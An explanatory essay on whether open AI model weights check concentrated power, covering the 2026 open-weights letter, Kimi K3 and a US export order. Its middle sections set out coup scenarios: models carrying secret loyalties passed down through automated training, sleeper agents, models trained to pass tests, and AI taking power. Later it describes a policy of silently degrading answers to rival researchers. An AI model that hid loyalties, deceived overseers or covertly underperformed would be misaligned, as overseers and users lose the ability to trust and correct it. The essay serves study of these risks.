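# Decentralising AI capability as a check on concentrated power, and whose interests openness and warnings of danger serve

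## The dispute and the terms it uses

Decentralising AI means spreading the ability to run, adapt or build capable AI systems across many independent actors. Its advocates present it as a check on concentrated power, where a few people make the important decisions and nobody else can check them. Opponents reply that wide release also equips attackers. Each side accuses the other of arguing for its own profit.

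In an open letter dated 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a large group of technology companies asked policymakers in Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on AI models that anyone can download. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had never advocated a ban but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

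The exchange runs three questions together:

1. Is concentrated control of AI dangerous?
2. Does wide access to AI prevent concentrated control?
3. Is either side's argument a cover for its interests?

Answering yes to (1) doesn't settle (2), as Amodei's position shows. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than any in the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. That would be an extreme concentration of control over AI, yet he calls it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its models, since the most dangerous one may be a model it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Someone who accepts this can fear concentration as much as the letter's signatories do and still expect little help from publishing models. The signatories think that relying on a few closed models leaves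 critical technology in the hands of a few providers, and that open models relieve the problem. The disagreement is about whether open models reduce concentration, and more alarm about concentration won't resolve it.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Much of the letter has little to do with power. Its signatories also want cheaper models, freedom from lock-in to one supplier, and control over their own data, which would all be reasons to keep models downloadable even if concentrated power posed no danger. Wide access might also prevent concentration and still be worse overall, if it lets enough people do serious harm.

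Question (3) is about the speakers, and both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue by selling access to systems they control, while downloadable models widen the demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of large developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture (rules that end up serving the regulated firms rather than the public). Fortune (2026) questioned the letter's signatories instead, asking whether the big AI companies meant it when they called for Chinese models to stay available.

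Amodei concedes that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. Even if it had been, his motive would not affect whether a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus. A proven motive does affect how far to trust a claim when the speaker's word is the only evidence for it.

Motives are also mixed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open models, lists both ideological and strategic reasons for openness. One of its cases is Mistral AI, a French developer that links its commitment to open models to France's wish for sovereignty in AI. A company's business model also doesn't determine what it will sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic.

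### Weights, and what it takes to use them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The program's design, called the architecture, fixes which calculations a computer performs on an input, and the weights determine the output.

During training, the developer's computers pass enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs come close to the wanted ones. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

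Running a finished model costs far less, though the largest models are still out of reach of a household. One example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that alarmed American developers in the weeks before the letter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, which the company stores at about four bits (half a byte) each, so they fill roughly 1.4 terabytes. The model uses 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks for each token (a word or piece of a word), and since any of them may be needed next, the whole file needs to sit in fast memory. The model needs less computation than its memory use suggests, because only 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total, are used to produce any one token.

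Thunder Compute, a cloud vendor, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do this arithmetic, for serving Kimi K3 to the public. The company rents out such chips, so it has some reason to emphasise this, but its memory figure agrees with the sum above. Smaller models need less hardware. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that the model, from October 2026, has 816 billion weights and runs on two linked Mac Studios, which are high-end Apple desktop computers. At the bottom of the range, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a model of 0.9 billion weights for watches and glasses.

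Somebody who has the file can do several things that a customer of a closed service cannot:

- Run the model on their own machines without asking anyone. Their data stays with them, and the model keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind.
- Alter it. "Fine-tuning" means training a finished model a little further on one's own examples, say in a minority language or on legal drafting. The same procedure can strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.
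- Study it from the inside, and test it without the developer watching.
- Copy it and pass it on. Once copies are in circulation the developer cannot recall them, and cannot make anyone install a fix.

A customer of a closed service sends a request and gets an answer. The provider can monitor and refuse requests, change the model's safeguards and cut the customer off. Some closed services offer fine-tuning, but the provider keeps the weights. The two sides mostly agree on these facts but judge them differently. Axios noted that Amodei sees the developer's loss of control over open models as the danger. Supporters of open models see it as their strength, because no single company can then decide who uses a model or how.

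Renting an open model from a cloud company brings only part of this freedom. Databricks, which hosts Kimi models for its business customers, reserves the right to suspend a customer's access immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms. The customer can move the work to another host, but would still depend on that host for access.

### Degrees of openness

A *closed model* is one whose developer keeps the weights and sells or grants access through its own service. *Open weights* are trained parameters that anyone can download, modify and run. *Open-source AI* requires much more than open weights, but people often use the phrase for models that don't qualify.

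The usual definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls "data information". For this last item, the developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must also list where to get any data that is public or for sale, but it does not have to release all the data itself.

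| Degree | What outsiders receive | What the developer keeps | A current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers, through an app or a programming interface | Weights, training data and code, and the power to refuse or cut off a user | Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | The weights, under a licence that may restrict their use | Usually the training data and the training code | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
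| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code, and snapshots of the weights from stages of the training | Very little | K2 Horizon 7B (IFM) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a finer scale of seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with all their components and no restrictions on use. It classes Meta's older Llama models as open-weight because Meta attached restrictive licences and did not release the training code. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* goes further and treats openness as a matter of degree for each of several components, so a developer can publish its code, for instance, but disclose almost nothing about how it evaluated the model.

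A model's label needs checking against the files released with it. When IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released the K2 Horizon family in September 2026, CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported six models together with the data and methods behind them. IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* confirms this for the 7-billion-weight model. For the largest and most capable model, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* provides the final weights and promises that the data, training code and intermediate snapshots will follow, so at release that model was open-weight but not yet fully open.

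*Open research* means publishing methods, results and evaluations, with or without the model's weights. Anthropic keeps its weights closed but has taken part in research with a company called AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. Ai2, an American non-profit laboratory, announced a series of releases in November 2026 covering model training, research agents and multimodal AI, aiming to open the whole stack to other researchers. A developer can also release weights while explaining little about how it made them.

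### Four things that can be concentrated

"Concentration" is as slippery a word as "open". People use it for at least four things.

**Chips and computing power** means the processors, the factories that make them and the data centres that house them. A laboratory can be open in everything else and still depend heavily on others for these. Ai2 publishes about as much as any laboratory, but it runs its new research infrastructure on Nvidia systems, under a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

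**Frontier capability** means having the most capable AI systems at a given time. A laboratory can have it for months without selling anything.

**Market share** is the fraction of customers, or of their spending, that a firm has.

**Political power** is the ability to make decisions that bind other people. It becomes concentrated when nobody else can check those decisions. A large market share may lead to concentrated political power, but a company with most of the customers can still lose a lawsuit or face a new law, and the army in Amodei's scenario would have power without any customers. Officials can also influence decisions at firms they don't own. The Straits Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that President Trump and Vice-President Vance personally intervened in the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, partly because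 they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models.

Kimi K3 is a good case for seeing how these come apart. Its release did spread capability. Anyone with 1.56 terabytes of disk space can fetch the file, and in Moonshot's own tests it comes close to the closed models of last summer on many tasks: on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (On CritPt, a reasoning test, it trailed both by a clear margin.)

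Control over the market for Kimi K3 spread much less. Under Moonshot's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. According to the technology blog Interconnected, that threshold is low enough that almost every cloud platform will meet it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. He also gave Moonshot credit for never calling the licence "open source".

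Releasing the weights did not redistribute the chips. The download page names a Dell server with Nvidia processors as compatible hardware, so a new user of the model may well become a new Nvidia customer. Nvidia also owns Hugging Face, the site from which people download the weights. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* remarked that the same company makes the chips and can control how the models reach their users. Political power is the hardest of the four kinds of power to judge from a download. No official gained or lost office because of Kimi K3, and the dispute is over whether spreading such models would help people resist an official who abused their office.

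### The camps

Huang is the most vocal advocate of open weights in Washington. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator take the same side, as do Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and academics like Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories to the letter by 2 August. Amodei is the most prominent advocate of caution about releasing the most capable models. OpenAI is hard to place because it joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models two days before the date on the letter, then signed the letter within days. The Trump administration supports American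 open-weight models while it considers making US companies disclose their use of Chinese ones, and two Republican committee chairs in the House want to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models at all. A separate letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, was signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei. It mainly asks the US to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

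## How control of AI could become control of a society

Having the most capable AI is not enough to rule a country. A ruler also needs soldiers to enforce decisions, officials to carry them out and workers to fund the state, and any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to journalists. The main fear about concentrated AI is that AI could do their work, so whoever controlled it would need the consent of far fewer people.

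Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three risk factors for such coups: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help someone seize power. They are writing about AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

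### People who can refuse

An invented example illustrates how much the number of participants in a plot matters. Suppose that a plot fails if even one participant refuses or leaks, and that each has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A plot that needs *n* people then survives with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 13% for 100 people and about 90% for five.

The result depends heavily on the 2% figure. At 0.5%, the plot of 100 would survive about 61% of the time. The assumption of independence is even weaker, because people who are deciding whether to join a coup watch one another. Davidson explained this in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so each tries to guess which side will win and joins it. The plotters seize the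 radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement comes true. In the extreme case where all 100 people copy one another, the plot survives 98% of the time, even with the original 2% figure.

This helps explain how very small forces have taken over countries. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The same mechanism protects established democracies, where military coups almost never happen. Their soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and a general who wants to overthrow it has to break that expectation first.

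Elected leaders have had more success at removing the checks on their own power from inside. In Venezuela this took decades, and the future autocrat went to prison at one point. Such a leader needs judges, officials and party members to cooperate for years, and has to give them a justification they can accept. If AI could do their jobs, the leader would not need to offer one.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

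"Loyal" means here that a system follows one person's instructions even when they break the law. For loyal AI to give a head of state control of a country, three things need to happen:

1. AI becomes good enough to replace soldiers and officials.
2. The government actually replaces a substantial number of them.
3. The replacements obey the leader when the leader and the law conflict.

The last step could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The head of state argues that a commander-in-chief must be able to command them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. This is easier to imagine because today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether an order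 is legal. If an army removed the operators without replacing their judgement, it would lose that check.

Davidson told AXRP that robots might need to make up only 10% of the army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, which is the same logic as Singh's. He also thought that the letter of American law might not forbid a robot army that obeys the president, though he believed such an army would violate the constitution's intent.

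Step 2 is the most obvious place for the chain to break, because armies buy new technology slowly. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours raised this with Hadshar, she replied that the slowness made her more worried. An army that has bought little AI has had little practice vetting it, and a war could then force it to buy a lot at once. This is a good reason to start vetting early, but a weaker reason to expect a coup in peacetime, when slow procurement gives legislators and courts years to object.

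They could also intervene at step 3, by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders or by dividing command so that no single official controls enough of it. A requirement to refuse illegal orders would be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, because the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is, and commanders may not trust a machine to decide between them.

A leader might also hesitate to hand an army to AI that he does not trust. AI is "misaligned" when it doesn't reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and a robot army with goals of its own would endanger the president too. But this only deters a leader who knows about the problem. Davidson pointed out that a president who wrongly believed the robots were loyal could still carry out the coup, then lose power to them.

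### Secret loyalties

An executive at an AI company has no authority over the army, so he would need to hide what he was doing. Forethought describes a route that very few people, perhaps only one, would need to know about. It begins inside the company, after AI has taken over most of the work of developing new models. The executive tells these AI systems to train the next model to appear to serve its users but secretly serve him. That model helps train its successor and passes on the hidden aim, and the process repeats for several generations. Eventually the company supplies the army with AI, and the executive can direct the army's systems whenever he chooses.

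Much has to go right for him to succeed. AI must do nearly all of the development, or an engineer will notice. He must be able to give the instruction without leaving a record that others read. The loyalty has to survive every round of training and every test, and the government has to rely on large numbers of the resulting systems.

Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models trained to hide their real goal until they can act on it, which shows that hidden goals are possible in principle. In April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. That could change if methods of hiding a loyalty improve faster than methods of finding one. Even with good methods, auditors might miss a loyalty because the company refuses to show them the training data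 or has much stronger AI than they do.

Davidson listed further obstacles in the AXRP interview. Somebody could test a stored copy of the model five years later, using a technique that didn't exist when the company trained it. A general-purpose model would probably not control weapons directly, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that work together in complicated ways, and make sure the executive controlled them all. Military reviewers looking for Chinese sabotage might also find the executive's. Davidson said this might turn out to be impossible.

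A company can add its own obstacle by separating the team that shapes a model's behaviour from the team that tests it. If the first team can read the testers' code, it can train the model to pass the tests.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a different objection. An executive who builds a model that deceives everyone else should worry that it is deceiving him too, and someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of that. Davidson was not convinced. He argued that the executive could hold back some tests from the model's training, and so have better evidence than any outsider. But he conceded that a plotter would want to push the company's AI into the army faster than its rivals, which an executive who feared misalignment would be reluctant to do.

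Of the three risk factors, this one seems like it could fail in the most ways. It depends on secrecy, whereas a president can demand loyal systems in public and call the demand legitimate.

### Exclusive access

A few people might also gain power if their AI were far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning, even if no army or ministry had deployed it. Their lead over others matters more than how capable the AI is, since rival groups with equally good AI could still keep one another in check.

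A gap in AI capability could open between developers. The cost of training already excludes nearly everyone, and a government might also merge the leading developers into one national project, for security or to pool their chips.

A gap in access to AI capability could also open inside a single developer. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought notes that their employees have been able to use versions with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict them further, and chief executives may exempt themselves. This is a problem for advocates of caution, because keeping a powerful hacking tool away from criminals leaves it with a few insiders unless the developer shares it with auditors, legislators or other outsiders, as Forethought recommends.

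Insiders who control AI might use it to hack an army's autonomous weapons and take them over, or to design new weapons and build them in automated factories. They might also use it for more traditional politics, such as winning elections, splitting the opposition and finding loopholes in a constitution.

Davidson was less sure about these paths than about loyal robot armies. He told AXRP that the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to obtain loyal systems, for instance by asking the AI how to win political approval for them or how to hide their loyalties. The three risk factors therefore reinforce one another. Secretly building an army to overthrow a government, with exclusive access alone, would require AI that could achieve a great deal with relatively few factories.

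Such a plot could fail for ordinary reasons. People notice factories, which need materials, electricity and land. Hacking an entire army is much harder if its weapons run on different software, though the weapons may still share weaknesses if one developer's AI designed them all. An independent group with comparable AI might also detect the preparations.

The relevant capabilities have advanced at different speeds. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Seizing power would take much more than skill at fundraising, including political strategy, which Davidson expected to come later than coding or mathematics. A developer can check a proof automatically but cannot quickly find out whether a plan to outmanoeuvre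 a parliament would work.

### How a small lead could grow

A developer that is only slightly ahead of its rivals would have trouble overpowering anyone. Forethought and 80,000 Hours therefore both consider automated AI research very important. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. The first developer to automate this work could widen its lead over the others.

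As a simplified example of how the gap would grow, suppose that two companies advance at the same speed and the leader is three months ahead. The leader then automates its research and starts progressing ten times faster. By the time the other company reaches the same point and speeds up just as much, three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would previously have made in two and a half years. It is still three months ahead, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

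The speed-up may not last, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each round of improvement brought only 70% of the gain of the round before, progress from this source would level off at a total of about 3.3 times the first gain. Progress would keep accelerating if each round brought a larger gain than the last, until something else ran short. That would probably be chips, because additional AI researchers and their experiments both need computers to run on. A follower could also catch up by copying what the leader had found.

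Expert opinion gives the loop moderate support. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave a median probability of 20% to explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* evidently also take the possibility seriously. They know more than outsiders about what happens inside the companies, but their letter is weaker evidence than a measurement of how much each improvement speeds up the next.

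However, Kimi K3 came close to the closed models in Moonshot's tests, which would be surprising if one developer had already pulled far ahead of everybody else. A loop could still start later, or some company could already be using a much stronger, unreleased model internally.

Hadshar doesn't think the danger depends entirely on the loop. She told 80,000 Hours that she expected considerable gaps even without a very large loop, because rich people and organisations can buy more computing power and turn it directly into more AI labour. Today a billionaire who wants a million workers has to find, persuade and organise them.

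### Slower routes

Power could also concentrate without a coup. Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on two gradual processes, one economic and one that affects people's ability to understand events.

The economic argument is that AI could remove a government's selfish reasons to look after its citizens. Healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax, and unhappy ones can strike. A government would lose these reasons if AI did nearly all the work and AI companies paid nearly all the tax. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on revenue from oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people.

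Norway is the usual counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy. One explanation is that Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, which would be reassuring for other established democracies. Another is that it depends less on the money. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, against 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If this is the reason, established democracies have less cause for reassurance, because AI might eventually provide almost all of a state's revenue. Norway fits both explanations, so we can't tell from its example which one is right.

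The argument also assumes that political rights depend on economic usefulness. This is its weakest step, because pensioners and unemployed people vote in every democracy. When her interviewer raised this, Hadshar agreed that values matter as well as incentives, and she didn't expect the United States to abolish the vote. She described a country where elections continue but decide very little. Parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI, the candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She expects some redistribution of wealth, so people might be comfortable, but they would have no labour to withhold if the government began to mistreat them.

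There may be time to prepare. If AI replaces office work before robots can replace manual work, manual workers could become more valuable for a while and use that leverage to demand lasting protections.

A more extreme possibility is that one company or country grows so fast that it ends up with nearly all of the world's wealth. According to 80,000 Hours, it would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the benefits of trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output.

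Concentration of either kind would hurt most people, so they have reason to resist it, but Hadshar worries that they might not notice it. AI companies and governments may conceal what their systems can do. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers whose answers favour the company that built them, whether or not the company intended this. Powerful groups could also run persuasion campaigns aimed at individual legislators.

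80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the dynamics it describes, and there is evidence against it. Hadshar's interviewer cited research co-authored by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from established outlets and are harder to mislead than many assume. Hadshar replied that this will change as people use AI to filter a growing amount of information. She was also thinking more of journalists and judges than of the general public, since a few misinformed people in those positions could weaken an important check. AI might also make facts easier for everyone to verify. Hadshar hopes so, but expects the powerful to have better tools than everyone else.

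In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their society without anyone intending harm, through many separate decisions that each look sensible. A company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, a ministry automates its casework because AI is faster, and people turn to AI for advice and entertainment because they prefer it. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them. Unlike in a coup, power might end up with the AI systems themselves, leaving even the executives and officials at the top without control.

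### Reasons to expect less concentration

80,000 Hours concedes that power may stay distributed by default. AI might be only modestly better than people at persuasion or research. The feedback loop might be weak, and competition might keep giving the public better models.

A more basic objection is that nobody has the AI that these scenarios require. Forethought said in 2025 that the necessary capabilities were far beyond existing systems, and Hadshar has said that if AI stopped improving now, she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power. Her concern therefore rests on a forecast, and someone who expects AI to improve slowly has good reason to discount it. Safeguards that take years to establish would still have to be in place before those capabilities arrive.

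Institutions may adapt, too. Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most of the people who are powerful today. Voters, courts, rival companies and jealous politicians all have reasons to resist it, and long experience of doing so. Hadshar replies that they might have too little time or too poor a view of what was happening. She adds that companies and countries are already competing for dominance in AI even though most of them must lose. Her point about time and information depends on fast progress, but her point about competition doesn't, since people often fail to cooperate even when they have plenty of both.

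Forethought thinks the risk would be much higher with only one AI company than with several equally capable ones, but it still sees a serious risk with several. A leader who wants a loyal army needs control over what the army buys rather than a technological lead, because he can demand the same obedience from every supplier. His opponents might have AI that is just as good, but as Davidson told AXRP, they could not install it on the army's robots.

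## How wide access is supposed to check power

If a president's opponents cannot install their own AI on the army's robots, it is fair to ask what good it does them to have any. Advocates of wide access give several answers, often within a single paragraph:

1. Resistance: groups with comparable AI can stop one another from taking over.
2. Exit: users can leave a supplier that mistreats them.
3. Inspection: outsiders can examine a model and find its faults.
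4. Defence: people under attack can use tools as good as the attacker's.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and they require different kinds of access. For example, users may need only a second supplier to be able to leave the first, while outsiders need a model's weights, or something close to them, to inspect it.

The technology companies' letter of July 2026 relies mostly on exit, inspection and defence. Three individuals have made the case at greater length: Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain; and Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks. All three fear concentrated power but disagree about how much capability everyone should have.

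### Rivals who can resist

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) opposes a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can for a pen or a computer. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would therefore have to keep the model itself from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service. The developer's staff would still have the full model, and would pull further ahead by fine-tuning it, studying its internal workings and using it to build the next one. Outsiders who wanted the same power would train their own model if they could afford to, and some of the others would steal the weights or bribe someone for them, so criminals would also gain full access. Howard expects a difference in power that large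 to end in violence or subservience, as he thinks such differences have in the past, so he proposes giving everyone the full model.

Publishing a model gives everyone the same file, but people still need chips to run it, and a group with more chips can run more copies. Suppose a government owns 640,000 suitable chips and its opponents own 640. If each installation uses the 64 chips that Moonshot reportedly recommends for serving Kimi K3 to the public, the government can run 10,000 installations and the opposition ten. Ten may be plenty for finding a loophole in an emergency law or a security flaw in a ministry's software, where one good answer is enough. But they would fall far short of 10,000 at watching a population or arguing with every voter.

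Howard expected computing power to spread as well. In 2023 he put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which thousands of large companies could afford, and he thought volunteers might pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers. That cost estimate is now badly out of date. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities essentially cannot get access to the best systems. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a "research commons", a shared institution with enough computing power to work near the frontier. But he concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. He hopes that having less money will lead its researchers to ideas the big laboratories overlook. That might happen,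 but it is a much weaker claim than saying the commons could compete with them.

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, calls a balance between rival AIs "inherently unstable" and doubts it would last even if it began evenly. His evidence comes from Ethereum, whose network stays secure partly because its computers run several independently written programs. One of these, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people in the community worked to reduce it. Buterin concludes that keeping such a balance takes constant deliberate effort. If AI can improve itself, he expects the strongest system to pull ahead quickly, and he thinks nobody could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than people. He is speculating about systems that don't exist yet, but he has spent years trying to keep a large network decentralised and would presumably prefer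 a different answer.

The letter itself contains a more ordinary precedent. Microsoft and the other signatories note that open-source software now supports most of the internet, including systems that the world's largest technology companies use. This shows how much people can build on shared code, but also that a few companies can become enormous while everyone has the same code, because those companies have the data centres and the customers.

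Resistance looks most plausible against a group that relies on exclusive access, the third of Forethought's risk factors. If a faction uses AI to search a constitution for loopholes, opposition lawyers with a similar model can look for the same loopholes and perhaps close them first. Resistance looks least plausible against a government with an army of loyal machines.

### Leaving a supplier

The argument that wide access lets users leave a supplier rests on fewer assumptions. Someone who can switch to another model, or keep running a copy of the current one, has less to fear from a supplier that raises prices, censors answers or changes its terms. The supplier knows this and behaves better. The letter's signatories have this in mind when they object to lock-in.

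This works only if the alternative is good enough and outside the control of whoever caused the trouble, and if the user knows that something is wrong. Two episodes from the summer of 2026 tested these conditions.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

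The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from the company under the order, so it deserves some caution. The government's letter withdrawing the order mentioned "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In trade law, diversion means that goods reach someone who should not have them, so officials may also have worried about who would obtain the models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported that some technologists blamed the order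 on Anthropic's own warnings about its models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after they began, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers began regaining access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

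During those 18 days, customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its rivals. But the threat came from a government, so switching to another American closed model would have left them just as exposed to the next order. Anthropic itself warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. Somebody running downloaded weights on their own machines would have been safe from a sudden cut-off, because there was no company for the government to order. An order to one company took away a model that, by the company's account, hundreds of millions of people could use, and this is probably the best evidence from 2026 for the letter's claim that a small number of closed models are "single points of failure".

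Downloaded weights would have given customers continuity, though with some loss of quality, since Kimi K3 appeared only in July, after the order had ended. Many customers also rent open models from cloud companies, and governments can give orders to those companies too. Customers' ability to leave did little to restrain the government, because it loses no revenue when a company's customers go elsewhere. The reports connect the end of the order with Anthropic's commitments, and none mentions pressure from departing customers.

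Anthropic's hidden limits on AI researchers posed a different kind of problem because the supplier itself made the decision. Konwinski describes a policy under which the company could silently degrade a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected that Anthropic was altering Fable 5's behaviour without telling users, and the company reversed course within the same month. Konwinski does not report Anthropic's reasons. In posts collected by Willison (2026), Howard linked the policy to the debate over slowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. He complained that Anthropic had kept its best model for its own frontier research while announcing that it would "sabotage" others who tried the same.

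An outright refusal would have given researchers a reason to look elsewhere. Someone who receives a subtly worse answer is more likely to blame their own experiment and stay with the supplier. So researchers could not have corrected this policy by leaving while it remained secret. Public criticism seems to have corrected it quickly, which is a point in favour of a free press and outspoken researchers, whatever one thinks of open weights. A local copy of a model would also have helped, because its developer cannot later change its answers for a particular user, and the user can repeat the same test to check. The developer may still have trained unwanted behaviour into the model before release.

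Howard proposed a rule in reply: the laboratory with the best model may not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else may. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. It wouldn't, since a follower could use the leader's model to build a better one. What the rule could do is keep the gap between them small, which is closer to Howard's actual concern. (He added that he doesn't want to slow self-improvement at all.)

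Even a perfect freedom to leave has a limited effect on political power, because it only constrains people who need customers, and a ruler with loyal machines doesn't need them. The freedom can also shrink while the underlying standards stay open. Konwinski offers the early internet as a model, crediting engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee with keeping its foundations open to anyone. Email still runs on open standards, and in principle anybody can set up a server. In practice a few large providers handle most of it. Buterin blames spam, since the protections against it made small servers so hard to run that most people gave them up.

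### Outsiders who can look inside

The letter argues that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine an open one, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Konwinski compares this to medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Howard borrows the computer-security maxim that a system is not safe merely because its design is secret.

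Researchers who have a model's weights, and the time and hardware to test it, can probe it and publish what they find. Other people can then repair the model or stop using it. The most valuable finding for checking concentrated power would be a hidden loyalty to the developer or to a government.

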